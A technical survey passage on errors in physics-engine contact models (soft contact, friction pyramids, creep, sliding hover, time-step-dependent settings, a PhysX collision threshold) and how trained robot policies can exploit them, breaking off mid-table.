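The clearest documented case of a policy exploiting a springy floor comes from Schwarke and colleagues. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to move forward at 1 m/s, using gradients computed through the simulator, and compared several contact models. A spring and damper with a stiffness of 12,000 N/m gave the highest reward, averaged over five training runs, and the deepest overlap with the ground. The robot had learned to bounce as if on a trampoline, and they attribute the higher reward to this. When they ran a policy trained on this contact model in a simulation with hard contact, the robot lost its balance and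 fell within a few time steps.

Their settings made bouncing easy because the damping coefficient was 3 N·s/m and the damper acted only while a foot was moving into the ground. For a foot carrying 1 kg, this gives a damping ratio of at most 0.014, about a tenth of the level at which the 2 N trick stops working. They could not simply stiffen the floor, because a stiffer floor made the gradients grow until training failed.

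Schwarke and colleagues do not report rerunning the bouncing policy with smaller time steps. The bounce would probably survive, because the spring remains in the model as the time step shrinks to zero. But they note that this contact model's behaviour also depends on the step size, so some of the extra reward could come from discretization error. The fall occurred in a second simulation, and they left tests on a real robot for later.

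Those tests also included a third contact model, which computes forces as hard contact does but scales them by an S-shaped function of the gap between the foot and the ground. At the setting used in training, the ground exerts about 27 per cent of the full force on a foot 1 cm above it. Despite this large error, policies trained with the model walked normally when rerun with hard contact, and *DiffSim2Real* (2024) reports that such policies also worked on a real robot. So a soft contact model does not always produce exploits. The robot could gain reward from the energy that the trampoline floor stored and returned, but a force that merely starts too early seems to have offered no comparable gain.

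An older case involves bodies that overlap completely. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each candidate with the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. Lehman and colleagues recount that the algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point, an arrangement the model was never meant to handle and to which it gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model, and evolution then found another arrangement that violated a different physical law. The energy depended only on the atoms' positions, so there was no time step to refine. This is the clearest example of an exploit of overlap that does not depend on the time step, though it did not involve a moving body.

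Evidence from robotic assembly is less direct. *Factory* (2022), which introduced a simulator for tasks such as screwing a nut onto a bolt, says that simulator developers commonly see learning agents find and exploit inaccuracies. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the same warning for a robot that inserts pegs into holes with 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance. At that scale, a 1 mm overlap is enough to make a misaligned peg fit.

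Their remedy measures the overlap during training. In each episode, a program samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg and finds how deeply they penetrate the part with the hole. If the deepest overlap exceeds 1 mm, the episode does not count towards training. Otherwise, the program reduces the return according to the depth. They trained policies with both rules, with either one alone and with neither, and tested each over 5 random seeds with 1,000 trials per seed. With both rules, the robot succeeded in 84.9 to 87.6 per cent of trials, depending on how much overlap was allowed in a success. The other three versions stayed below 40 per cent.

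These numbers do not show a successful exploit. If the policy trained without the remedy had learned to force pegs through the walls, its success rate would have been high when every insertion counted and low when only clean ones did. It was low in both cases. The overlap seems to have distorted training without giving the robot a reliable way to insert pegs by forcing them through the walls.

Apparently, no one has published a test in which an exploit of soft or overlapping contact survived a rerun with smaller time steps. The closest published fix that changed the time step was for Cheney's vibrating soft robots, which sank into the ground because the step was too large. The claim that such exploits can pass a refinement check therefore rests on the equations and the carbon case, not on a direct test with a robot.

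### When softness is realistic

A soft contact is not necessarily an error. MuJoCo's developers argue that all materials deform and that the parts of a robot that touch the world are usually soft by design. Castro, Han and Masterjohn (2023), in *Irrotational Contact Fields*, make the same point about gripper surfaces and padded feet. On this view, perfectly rigid contact is also an approximation, and it may be less accurate than soft contact for a rubber foot.

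Some researchers use the softness deliberately. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a humanoid robot for soft ground by varying MuJoCo's time constant between 0.02 and 0.4 seconds. The resting depth grows with the square of the time constant, so with the default impedance a freely resting body would sink a fraction of a millimetre at 0.02 seconds and about 8 cm at 0.4 seconds. In *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026), the spring is in the robot's feet. The researchers trained policies for several foot stiffnesses and tested each policy on stiffnesses it had not been trained on.

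Whether a behaviour is an exploit therefore depends on the real contact. If the real 1 kg body stands on a rubber pad that compresses by 1 mm under its weight and has little damping, the 2 N trick also works in reality, and the policy has learned something useful. A soft contact model is in error when its stiffness or damping has the wrong value, or when its force follows the wrong law.

### Measured force laws

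Engineers have contact laws that experiments support. The best known is Heinrich Hertz's law for elastic bodies. For a ball of radius R pressed against a flat surface, it gives

f = (4/3)·E·√R·δ^(3/2)

where E combines the elasticity of the two materials. The contact stiffens as it deepens, because the touching area grows. Doubling the depth multiplies the force by 2.8, compared with 2 for a linear spring.

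The Hunt–Crossley law describes how a contact loses energy. Castro and colleagues combine it with a linear spring:

f = k·δ·(1 + D·δ̇)

where D sets the dissipation and the force never falls below zero. The damping is proportional to the overlap, so the force starts from zero when the bodies touch. An ordinary damper with c = 20 N·s/m would produce a sudden 20 N on a body arriving at 1 m/s, before there was any overlap at all.

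According to Castro and colleagues, earlier contact models of the type used in MuJoCo could not include such laws, because the mathematics that makes those models quick to solve also fixes the form of their softness. Their own method, implemented in the robotics toolkit Drake, accepts Hertz's law as well, although they say users often find the linear spring satisfactory. MuJoCo's default values are not measurements of any particular floor, but its settings can be fitted to measurements, and it offers a format for doing so that specifies the virtual spring and damper directly.

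Engines described as rigid can have the same problem. Castro and colleagues point out that some solvers prevent overlap with a repulsive force that grows as the gap closes. One such method, Incremental Potential Contact, typically applies this force within 0.1 to 1 mm of the surface. The bodies never overlap, but they rest on a thin springy layer whose stiffness the solver sets for numerical reasons.

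The choice of force law matters even when the resting depth is right. Suppose the 1 kg body sinks 0.98 mm into each of two simulated floors, one modelled with a linear spring and the other with Hertz's law. Small oscillations have a period of 63 ms on the linear floor and 51 ms on the Hertz floor, because the Hertz contact is 1.5 times as stiff around that depth. Each simulation converges to its own period as h shrinks. Measuring the depth under a second weight would distinguish the floors, since a 4 kg body of the same shape would sink 3.9 mm into the linear floor and 2.5 mm into the Hertz floor.

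## Friction approximations that persist at any step size

Friction is harder to compute than the push of a springy floor. Its limit depends on the normal force, which the engine is still solving for in the same step, and friction at one contact can change the normal force at another. Kurtz and Castro note that the full problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Engines therefore solve an easier problem, and Beker and colleagues match each simplification to an error. Some engines replace the round friction cone with a pyramid, which makes friction depend on direction. Some let friction grow smoothly with sliding speed, which makes contacts creep under load. Others drop a term from the contact law, which makes sliding bodies lift off the surface but lets the forces come from a convex optimization, with no false minima where a solver could get stuck. MuJoCo and Drake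 combine the last two simplifications.

### Pyramids in place of cones

Friction has two components along the surface, f_x and f_y, and Coulomb's law limits their combined size: f_x² + f_y² ≤ (μ·f_n)². A common shortcut limits each component separately:

|f_x| ≤ μ·f_n and |f_y| ≤ μ·f_n

The approximation replaces the circle of allowed friction forces with a square drawn around it, which turns the friction cone into a four-sided pyramid and makes all the inequalities linear. Beker and colleagues note that the resulting problem always has a solution, which a direct method can find exactly.

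The friction limit is correct along the two axes, but along the diagonal both components can reach their limits at once, so friction can be as large as √2·μ·f_n, 41 per cent too high. With μ = 0.5, a real block starts to slip on a slope of 26.6°, while a simulated block can hold on a slope of up to 35.3° if the slope runs along the diagonal.

The square can also lie inside the circle with its corners on the axes, which gives the constraint |f_x| + |f_y| ≤ μ·f_n. Friction along the diagonal is then 29 per cent too weak, and the block slips at 19.5°. Adding sides reduces the error but requires more computation at every contact. An eight-sided pyramid around the cone makes friction at most 8 per cent too strong.

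The pyramid also changes the direction of the friction force. Friction on a sliding body removes as much energy as its limits allow. If those limits form a circle, the force points directly against the motion, but if they form a square, it nearly always points toward a corner. Le Lidec and colleagues demonstrated this with a cube sliding across a plane. The cube should have moved in a straight line until it stopped, but with the pyramid it veered sideways.

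The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a block starts at 2 m/s on a floor with μ = 0.5, in a direction 30° away from one of the friction axes. As the time step h goes to zero, it stops here:

| Limit on friction | Steepest slope held | Distance forward | Distance sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (Coulomb) | 26.6° | 40.8 cm | 0 |
| Square around the circle | 26.6° to 35.3° | 31.6 cm | 6.5 cm, towards the axis |
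| Square inside the circle | 19.5° to 26.6° | 53.0 cm | 10.2 cm, towards the diagonal |

None of the limits contains the time step h. Engines often work with impulses (force times h) instead of forces, but h then multiplies both sides of each inequality and cancels. A refinement check would therefore use the same square at every step size.

Le Lidec and colleagues give the outer square and list it for Bullet and ODE, two long-established open-source engines, and for PhysX and DART. Castro, Permenter and Han (2021), in *An Unconstrained Convex Formulation of Compliant Contact*, report that ODE, DART and the commercial engine Vortex use pyramids. Beker and colleagues also report separate limits on each friction component in Bullet and ODE's QuickStep solver. They mention a polygon inside the circle only as an option in solvers that alternate between normal forces and friction.

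An optimizer could gain from either square by choosing its direction. With the outer square, a robot that brakes from 2 m/s along the diagonal stops in 28.8 cm instead of 40.8 cm. It can also stand on a 30° ramp where a real robot would slide off. With the inner square, dragging a 1 kg block along the diagonal takes 3.5 N instead of 4.9 N, which helps a policy that has to move objects.

The outer square also changes what happens when a body slides in one direction and carries a load in another. On a tray that slopes at 20° and shakes from side to side, a real object gradually slides downhill, because friction mostly opposes the shaking and leaves little to hold the object up. If the friction axes line up with the tray, a simulated object can slide from side to side and still have its full grip in the downhill direction, so it doesn't move downhill. A policy could therefore keep objects on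 a shaking tray in simulation but let them slide off a real one.

### Smoothed friction and creep

Many simulators replace Coulomb's law with a curve that assigns one friction force to each sliding speed v. Kurtz and Castro use

f_t = μ·f_n·v / √(v² + v_s²)

where v_s is a small speed called the stiction tolerance. Well above v_s the formula gives almost exactly μ·f_n. At zero speed it gives no friction at all, so a contact can only resist a sideways load by sliding. A load of r times the friction limit makes it creep at

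v = v_s·r / √(1 − r²)

This speed follows from a balance of forces and does not depend on the time step.

The 1 kg block with μ = 0.5 that stays at rest under a 3 N push is a convenient test. The push is 61 per cent of the friction limit, so the simulated block creeps at 0.77·v_s. Kurtz and Castro list values of v_s that differ by a factor of 1,000:

| Simulator | v_s | Drift in 10 s under 3 N | Force to move the block at 1 mm/s |
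|---|---|---|---|
| CENIC | 0.1 mm/s | 0.8 mm | 4.88 N |
| Simbody (biomechanics) | 1 cm/s | 7.7 cm | 0.49 N |
| Hyfydy (biomechanics) and MSC Adams (engineering) | 10 cm/s | 77 cm | 0.05 N |

The last two columns use Kurtz and Castro's formula for all the simulators. But Simbody, for example, uses a different smooth curve, so its exact drift would differ.

A policy rewarded for moving the block 5 cm could push it with 3 N and wait. At v_s = 1 cm/s this takes about seven seconds, and a smaller time step would not prevent it. On a real floor, the same push would never move the block. A large v_s also makes slow motion almost free of friction, as the last column shows, so a policy with a weak motor can move heavy objects by moving them slowly. At v_s = 0.1 mm/s, both effects are too small to matter in most short tasks.

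The value of v_s matters more for mechanisms that friction is supposed to lock. In *Irrotational Contact Fields*, Castro and colleagues simulated a finger of the BarrettHand, a robot hand whose worm gears keep an outside force from pushing the finger back. They set the friction in these gears 5 per cent above the minimum needed to lock them. At that margin, the formula gives a creep of about three times v_s under an outside load. Their v_s of 0.1 mm/s gives a creep of 0.3 mm/s, but a v_s of 10 cm/s would give about 30 cm/s, and the gears would hardly lock.

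A large v_s allows larger time steps in engines that compute friction from the speed at the start of each step. Near zero speed, smoothed friction acts like a damper with coefficient μ·f_n/v_s, and these engines become unstable when h exceeds 2·m·v_s/(μ·f_n). For the 1 kg block, that limit is 41 ms at v_s = 10 cm/s and 0.04 ms at 0.1 mm/s. Engines that solve for the speed at the end of the step avoid this limit, which is how CENIC can use its small v_s.

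MuJoCo's contacts creep too, for a related reason. Its mixing rule, a = (1 − z)·a_free + z·a_ref, also applies along the surface, but there a_ref comes from the damper alone, without a spring. So a_ref = −b·v, and for a constant impedance z the damping is b = 2/(z·T), where T is the contact's time constant. Setting a to zero gives the creep speed of a body on a single point contact:

v = (1 − z)·T·a_free / 2

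With the default T of 20 ms, z = 0.9 and a 3 N load on a 1 kg object, the slip speed is 3 mm/s. Neither the time step nor the normal force appears in the formula. As a result, Beker and colleagues report, a pen held between two fingers slips downwards no matter how hard the fingers press. In Kurtz and Castro's formula, pressing harder at least slows the slip, because the load becomes a smaller fraction of the friction limit.

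In some solvers, creep shrinks with the time step. SAP, which Castro, Permenter and Han built for Drake, uses a friction curve that depends on the step. A body resting on the floor creeps at no more than about μ·σ·g·h, where h is the time step and σ is a setting that they fix at 0.001. With μ = 1, this limit is roughly 0.1 mm/s at a step of 10 ms and 0.01 mm/s at 1 ms. In one of their tests, a cylinder on a spring rolled back and forth on the floor, and slight slipping removed 10 per cent of the energy over about 1,000 oscillations. Ideal rolling would lose no energy. A policy that exploited SAP's creep would lose its gain when a tester reduced the step.

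### Why sliding bodies hover

The third approximation goes back to the mathematician Mihai Anitescu, who made the contact problem convex by changing its rule for sliding. In the exact discrete rule, a normal force f_n can act only if d/h + v_n is zero, where d is the gap at the start of the step and v_n the normal velocity at the end of it. Anitescu's version treats the force and the velocity as arrows in space and works as follows for a body that slides at speed v:

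1. The body must separate fast enough for its sliding speed: d/h + v_n ≥ μ·v.
2. The contact force must be perpendicular to the velocity, counting the gap term as part of the normal velocity: f_n·(d/h + v_n) + f_t·v_t = 0.
3. Friction has its full strength and opposes the sliding, so f_t·v_t = −μ·f_n·v.
4. Putting the third line into the second gives f_n·(d/h + v_n − μ·v) = 0.

If the floor pushes at all, the bracket must be zero. Multiplying it by h gives the gap at the end of the step:

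d + h·v_n = h·μ·v

The body slides h·μ·v above the floor, while the floor still supports its weight. With μ = 1, a speed of 1 m/s and a 10 ms step, it hovers at 1 cm. The height shrinks in proportion to h, so a refinement check can expose a behaviour that depends on this steady hover. Bodies that stick have v = 0 and do not hover.

The exact law avoids the problem by adding μ·v to the normal velocity before applying the first two rules. Beker and colleagues call this term the de Saxcé correction. It depends on the velocity the engine is solving for, and it makes the exact problem non-convex.

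SAP applies the same idea to a floor with stiffness k and a damper. The strength of the damper is k·τ, where τ is a dissipation time in seconds. While the body sticks, the normal force is

f_n = −k·(d + (h + τ)·v_n)

When the body slides, the convex model puts v_n − μ·v in place of v_n. (It also lowers the stiffness slightly, which can be ignored here.) At a steady height, v_n is zero, and the force reaches zero at a gap of

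d = (h + τ)·μ·v

The damper is there to resist a body that moves into the floor, but in this model it reacts to sliding at speed v as if the body were approaching at μ·v. That part of the push does not depend on the step size. With μ = 1, v = 1 m/s and τ = 50 ms, the two models compare like this:

| Time step | Hover, rigid model | Hover, compliant model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1.0 cm | 6.0 cm |
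| 1 ms | 0.1 cm | 5.1 cm |
| 0.1 ms | 0.01 cm | 5.01 cm |
| limit | 0 | 5.00 cm |

Reducing the compliant model's time step from 1 ms to 0.1 ms would change the height by less than 2 per cent, which a tester might take as a sign of accuracy.

A contact with a dissipation time of 50 ms is soft and heavily damped. For a 1 kg body at a damping ratio of 1, it has a stiffness of 1,600 N/m, and the body's weight would lower the hover from 5 cm to about 4.4 cm. At the same damping ratio, a contact as stiff as steel has a dissipation time of about 0.6 ms and a hover of 0.6 mm. The hover also requires the engine to include pairs of bodies that are not touching yet. *Irrotational Contact Fields* included all pairs less than 10 cm apart. An engine that included only overlapping pairs would not sustain a hover above the surface.

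### Lifting a body by sliding it

On a flat floor, a real normal force does no work on a sliding block because the block doesn't move vertically. In the convex model, the block rises while the floor pushes on it, so the normal force does positive work. Le Lidec and colleagues observed this with a cube that started on the plane at full sideways speed. The cube bounced, and its energy clearly differed from that of the exact solution.

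The first step of such a run can be worked out by hand for the rigid convex model. Let the block have mass m and speed v, start in contact with the floor and receive an upward impulse p. If h is small enough to neglect gravity within the step, then

v_n = p/m and v_t = v − μ·p/m

The convex rule requires v_n = μ·v_t, which gives

v_n = μ·v / (1 + μ²)

For μ = 0.5 and v = 1 m/s, the block leaves the floor at 0.4 m/s and keeps a forward speed of 0.8 m/s. In the next step, it satisfies the rule without any contact force, so it flies freely and reaches a height of about 8 mm. The result does not depend on the time step, so refinement does not remove this hop after a sudden start, although it does remove the steady hover of the rigid model.

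The error therefore depends on how the sliding begins. When Le Lidec and colleagues dragged a cube with a steadily growing force, its speed built up gradually, and the difference between the convex model and an accurate reference shrank in proportion to the time step. A body that falls onto the floor while moving sideways does not hop either, because the model starts to slow its fall before it touches down.

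A 1 kg block starts with 0.50 J and leaves the floor with 0.40 J, including 0.08 J of upward motion, so the hop does not create energy. At the contact, some of the energy that friction should have turned into heat lifts the block instead, as if it had met a short ramp. A policy rewarded for getting a puck past a 5 mm ledge could use this by striking the puck sideways.

With a compliant contact, a robot could hover in place for as long as its motors run, because the hover depends only on the relative speed of the two surfaces. For example, a robot could spin its wheels in opposite directions so that their friction forces cancel. With a rim speed of 5 m/s, μ = 1 and τ = 10 ms, the wheels would rise about 5 cm above the floor (5.5 cm at a 1 ms step), less whatever the robot's weight presses them down. A policy rewarded for the height of the robot's body would learn to spin the wheels on the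 spot and would pass a refinement check.

These gains, like the ones from pyramids and creep, are calculated from the contact laws. Le Lidec and colleagues' evidence comes from a simulated quadruped, whose walking speed on slippery, bumpy ground depended on the contact model. A planner controlled the robot by continually recomputing its motion to follow a target speed, and such a planner does not search for errors in the way that training does.

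### Is hovering acceptable?

Castro, Permenter and Han give several reasons for accepting the hover in robotics. Grasping, walking and rolling depend mostly on contacts that stick, and for these the convex model introduces no hover. The model also captures the moment when sliding begins, since it keeps Coulomb's limit. Robots usually slide things slowly, and a push at 10 cm/s with μ = 0.5 and τ = 1 ms leaves a permanent hover of 0.05 mm, which would matter in hardly any task. They add that for hard, inelastic contact, if τ is chosen close to h, the whole offset disappears with refinement.

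MuJoCo's developers defend the effect as realistic. They argue that an object resting on a soft surface sinks in a little, so one would expect it to rise slightly as it starts to slide when pushed sideways. This is a fair point about a body climbing out of its own dent, but it does not apply to a body that floats above the undisturbed surface. In the convex model, the height depends on the damping and the sliding speed, regardless of the dent's depth.

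The argument from slow sliding is sound for tasks that people design and watch. It is weaker for training, because nothing keeps an optimizer within the usual range of speeds if fast sliding earns more reward. Le Lidec and colleagues say it is still debated whether the hover rules out convex models for robotics. Kurtz and Castro see a practical drawback even without an exploit, because users who want less hover have to lower the damping, which may make the contact model less like the real material.

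### The Lagged model

*Irrotational Contact Fields* explains why convex models have this fault and offers a way around it. To obtain contact forces from an optimization, an engine needs a single function of the velocities whose slopes are the forces. Such a function exists only if the forces satisfy a symmetry condition:

∂f_t/∂v_n = ∂f_n/∂v_t

In Coulomb's law, friction depends on the normal force, which in turn depends on the normal velocity v_n, so the left side is not zero. The right side must therefore also be nonzero, which means the normal force changes with the sliding speed. The hover is a consequence of putting Coulomb friction into this form.

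Castro and colleagues' Lagged model makes both sides zero by computing friction from the normal force of the previous step:

f_t = μ·f_n,previous·v / √(v² + v_s²)

The current normal force no longer depends on sliding, so the hover is gone at every step size. Friction now lags by one step, but this delay shrinks with h. A second model, called Similar, keeps friction and normal force coupled within the step. Its hover no longer depends on τ, but a sliding contact becomes stiffer by a factor of 1 + μ·D·v, where D is the damping constant of the Hunt–Crossley law and v is the sliding speed. With μ = 0.5, D = 50 s/m and v = 10 cm/s, the contact is 3.5 times as stiff as the user specified.

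| Model | Hover as h → 0 | Stiffness during sliding as h → 0 | Creep as h → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | τ·μ·v | correct | vanishes |
| Similar | none | too high by 1 + μ·D·v | remains, set by v_s |
| Lagged | none | correct | remains, set by v_s |

Castro and colleagues call the Lagged model consistent, meaning it approaches its own continuous-time equations as the step shrinks. Those equations contain smoothed friction, so a loaded contact creeps at any step size, though slowly at their setting of 0.1 mm/s. SAP behaves the opposite way, since refining the step removes its creep but not its hover.

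Castro and colleagues first tested a 1 kg box on a conveyor belt that moved back and forth once a second, so that the box alternately stuck and slid. With the Lagged model, the box did not move vertically, and the normal force stayed equal to its weight. With SAP and Similar, the box rose and sank, and the normal force spiked whenever sliding stopped and the hover collapsed. They then compared the box's paths at time steps of 50, 10 and 2 ms with a Lagged run at a much finer step. The errors of Lagged and Similar kept falling as the step shrank, but SAP's error levelled off at the smallest step, although its dissipation time was only 1 ms.

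A steel ball that landed while moving sideways at 2 m/s showed the same pattern. SAP and Similar began pushing on the ball before it reached the floor, SAP first, and SAP's error again settled at a constant value. The reference in both tests came from the Lagged model, but the leftover error matches the hover formula.

The Lagged model did worse when contact forces changed abruptly. Castro and colleagues tested it on Painlevé's paradox, in which friction makes a sliding rod dig in and then jump, using a rod sliding across the floor at 10 m/s with μ = 2.3. At steps above 1 ms, the Lagged model could miss the impact entirely, because its friction was computed from an outdated normal force. The error shrank steadily at smaller steps, so a refinement check can find this fault.

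In the last comparison, which is the closest to a robot task, a simulated Franka hand held a bronze rod and moved it in a 3 cm circle, at a speed that varied between runs. Castro and colleagues measured how long the rod took to slip out. With no damping and a step of 0.2 ms, Lagged and Similar agreed to within 0.5 per cent. With damping, Similar's result was off by about 30 per cent, which they attribute entirely to the altered stiffness. A policy rewarded for holding on to the rod would benefit from that error. At 10 ms, Similar's error was smaller with damping than without, because the coarse step made the rod fall too early, the added stiffness made it fall too late, and the two errors partly cancelled. Castro and colleagues recommend the Lagged model over both alternatives.

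## Settings tied to the time step and thresholds that ignore it

The algebra behind the refinement check assumes that only the time step h changes between two runs. In a real engine, changing h may also change the contact stiffness, because some engines define contact settings per step and others limit them by the step size. If the stiffness differs between the two runs, comparing them no longer isolates the discretization error. Engines also contain thresholds in fixed units of length or area, and errors from these can remain at any time step.

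### ERP and CFM in the Open Dynamics Engine

The Open Dynamics Engine (ODE) has two numbers that control how contacts give way. The error reduction parameter (ERP) is the share of an overlap that the engine tries to remove in one step, 0.2 by default. Constraint force mixing (CFM) lets a contact yield in proportion to the force on it. ODE's *Manual* gives the values that reproduce a spring of stiffness k and a damper of strength c:

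ERP = h·k / (h·k + c)
CFM = 1 / (h·k + c)

Catto (2011), who develops the game physics engine Box2D, at first took the two parameters for fudge factors, but later concluded that the formulas have a real mathematical basis. Solving them for the physical quantities gives

k = ERP / (h·CFM)
c = (1 − ERP) / CFM

The time step appears in the stiffness but not in the damping. If a tester halves h and leaves ERP and CFM alone, every contact becomes twice as stiff. For a 1 kg body with ERP = 0.2 and CFM = 0.002 s/kg, the damping stays at 400 N·s/m and the rest changes as follows:

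| Time step | Stiffness | Resting depth | Damping ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 10,000 N/m | 0.98 mm | 2.0 |
| 5 ms | 20,000 N/m | 0.49 mm | 1.4 |
| 2.5 ms | 40,000 N/m | 0.25 mm | 1.0 |
| 1 ms | 100,000 N/m | 0.10 mm | 0.63 |
| 0.1 ms | 1,000,000 N/m | 0.01 mm | 0.20 |

At the largest time step, the floor is soft and sluggish. As the step h goes to zero, the stiffness grows without limit while the damping stays the same, so the simulated floor approaches a rigid one from which a ball rebounds without losing speed.

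This can cause a false alarm. If the real floor has a stiffness of 10,000 N/m and a damping of 400 N·s/m, the run at 10 ms used the right values and the finer runs used wrong ones. A policy that works on the real floor may fail in the finer runs, and the tester would reject it.

A tester can also wrongly reject a real exploit as an effect of the step size. To force the 52 mm part through a 50 mm slot, a robot arm has to add about 10 N to the part's weight at a stiffness of 10,000 N/m per rim, and about 30 N at 20,000 N/m. If the stiffness doubles when the step is halved, an arm that can push with 15 N succeeds at a 10 ms step and fails at 5 ms. The tester would blame the step size, but the higher stiffness causes the failure, and the trick would work at both steps if the stiffness stayed at 10,000 N/m.

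ODE's manual advises against varying the step within a run for the same reason. A resting object sinks slightly into the surface beneath it, to a depth that depends on the step, so varying the step makes the object jitter and may add energy.

### MuJoCo's minimum time constant

MuJoCo users normally set a contact's softness with a time constant in seconds, which does not change with the time step. But MuJoCo raises any time constant shorter than twice the time step to that value, because a stiffer contact could make the simulation unstable. Users can turn this safeguard off. When Zhou and colleagues did so in a scene with a 4 ms step, time constants of 4 ms and 1 ms both made the simulation diverge.

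At the default of 20 ms, the rule has no effect until the step exceeds 10 ms. It matters to users who want stiffer contacts. Suppose someone asks for T = 5 ms but trains at h = 10 ms. With an impedance of 0.9, the formulas for resting depth and creep give these values for a 1 kg block under a sideways push of 3 N:

| Time step | Time constant used | Resting depth | Creep speed |
|---|---|---|---|
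| 10 ms | 20 ms | 0.39 mm | 3.0 mm/s |
| 5 ms | 10 ms | 0.10 mm | 1.5 mm/s |
| 2.5 ms | 5 ms | 0.02 mm | 0.75 mm/s |
| 1.25 ms | 5 ms | 0.02 mm | 0.75 mm/s |

A quarter of the creep is permanent, but only the fourth run shows this. In the first three rows, the creep speed halves each time the step halves, so the observed order is exactly 1, as expected from an Euler method. Richardson extrapolation then gives a limit of 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 mm/s, and even a careful tester would conclude that the creep is entirely discretization error.

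### Drake's near-rigid mode

A very stiff contact oscillates faster than the simulator can follow. Castro and colleagues, who built the SAP solver for Drake, call a contact near-rigid when its period is no longer than about one time step. For such contacts, they replace the user's stiffness with one whose period equals the step, and they choose the dissipation time that makes the contact settle without overshooting:

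k = 4π²·m / h²
τ = h / π

For a 1 kg body, this gives about 390,000 N/m at a step of 10 ms and 39 million N/m at 1 ms. A body of any mass sinks in by g·h²/(4π²), which is 0.025 mm at 10 ms and negligible in most tasks.

The ratio of the step to the contact's period stays the same, so refinement never resolves the impact. If a body touches the floor at the start of a step with speed v, SAP's force law leaves it with

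v⁺ = v / (1 + 4π² + 4π) ≈ v / 53

at the end of that step, whether h is 10 ms or 0.01 ms. The body therefore loses 98 per cent of its speed at any step size. That suits the inelastic contacts that Castro and colleagues consider most relevant to robotics. But if the real object is a hard ball that bounces well, a policy that drops it into a shallow tray would succeed at every step size in simulation and fail in reality.

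The solver goes back to the stiffness the user set once the time step is short enough to resolve it. For a 1 kg body on a contact as stiff as steel, that happens at a step of roughly 2 ms, so a series of runs from 10 ms down to 0.5 ms would switch partway from the near-rigid mode to the user's stiffness. In a test where objects pile up in a box, Castro and colleagues set the stiffness to 10¹² N/m, which keeps the near-rigid mode on at any practical step.

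Because τ shrinks with the step in this mode, the hover of SAP's sliding bodies vanishes with refinement.

### Refining with the physical parameters held fixed

To test the time step alone, the tester has to keep the contact as it was during training, including any changes the engine made to the user's settings:

1. Calculate the physical values in force at the training step. In the ODE example they are 10,000 N/m and 400 N·s/m. In the MuJoCo example the time constant is 20 ms, not the 5 ms that the user entered. For a 1 kg body in Drake's near-rigid mode at 10 ms, they are about 390,000 N/m and 3.2 ms.
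2. Convert them back into the engine's settings at each smaller step. In ODE, ERP falls from 0.2 to 0.11 at 5 ms and 0.024 at 1 ms, while CFM rises slightly from 0.0020 to 0.0022 and 0.0024.
3. In MuJoCo, enter the 20 ms explicitly. The format that takes stiffness and damping directly also works, with values of 2,500 and 100 for this time constant and a damping ratio of 1.
4. In Drake, enter the stiffness and dissipation time explicitly. The near-rigid stiffness is proportional to mass, so a heavier object needs a different value.
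5. Leave a known weight on the floor at every step size and measure how far it sinks. If the depth changes with h, some setting is still tied to the step.

With these precautions, the runs can approach the limit model that belongs to the training contact.

### Objects thrown out of their containers

Zhou and colleagues found a different kind of error, caused by a fixed number in the collision code. They were studying how often robot benchmarks count a failure caused by the simulator as the policy's failure. Their tool, SimuGuard, records the motor commands, the motion of every object and all contacts at each physics step. It flags an object that has just touched something and then suddenly speeds up and travels at least 4 cm, unless a fall or a push from the robot could explain the speed. On one task, five robotics engineers judged the motion implausible in 37 of 40 flagged clips and in none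 of 20 comparison clips.

To find the cause of an ejection, SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its random seed and replays the whole episode. It cannot start from a saved state because such states omit contact information that PhysX carries from step to step, according to NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations*. In a test on 96 failed episodes, every replay matched its recording exactly.

A rerun repeats the episode with one setting changed. Zhou and colleagues usually made the change 0.1 seconds before the ejection, so that everything before it stayed identical. Changes made at the first step also affected the grasp and turned failures that involved no ejection into successes.

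They tested LingBot-VA, a model that predicts video together with the robot's actions, on all 50 RoboTwin tasks. Of 2,060 episodes, 80 contained an ejection, and 52 of those were failures. Forty of those 52 failures came from five tasks that place objects in thin-walled containers, where the model failed 44 times in total. A second model, HyVLA, showed the same pattern, with ejections in 6 of its 10 failures on these tasks.

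The same problem affected a scripted controller that knows the exact position of every object. RoboTwin skips any starting state in which this controller fails. In the task of placing a can in a basket, it skipped 22 starting states, and 16 of the failed runs contained an ejection. The error therefore also influenced which starting states the benchmark used.

### A threshold in square metres

Over 99 ejections, PhysX reported that the can was a median of 21.5 mm inside the basket wall at the moment of ejection, although the can had moved less than 1 mm in that step. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two colliding pieces were actually a median of 15 mm apart at the start of the step.

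PhysX measures the distance between two convex pieces with an algorithm called GJK. The algorithm combines corner points of both pieces into points, line segments and triangles, and moves step by step towards the closest pair. A triangle whose corners lie almost on a line is numerically useless, so the code discards it. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, discards a triangle with corners a, b and c if

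|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in metres. The cross product is twice the triangle's area, so this rule discards every triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm², however well shaped. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm already fails. Thin container walls consist of small pieces, which often produce such triangles.

After discarding the triangle, the algorithm can stop too early and return the wrong closest points. PhysX may then choose a face on the far side of a piece and report the gap plus that piece's thickness as an overlap. In one episode, it reported an overlap of 27.5 mm between pieces that were 21 mm apart.

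PhysX 5.4.0 lowers the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which discards only triangles smaller than about 0.06 mm². Zhou and colleagues ran the collision code outside the simulator on recorded positions. With the old threshold, the code returned all 20 false contacts they had traced, but changing to the new one removed them all and left the depth of four real contacts unchanged. Neither threshold depends on the time step, the solver tolerance or the number of iterations.

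### Why more solver iterations did not help

Zhou and colleagues tested how the engine reacts to a large overlap by placing the can at rest, without a robot, in 300 positions in and around the basket wall. Nearly all positions overlapped the wall by at least 5 mm. These overlaps were real, so the test separates the engine's response from the faulty distance measurement. They counted a can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm.

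| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Median exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX as in RoboTwin | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
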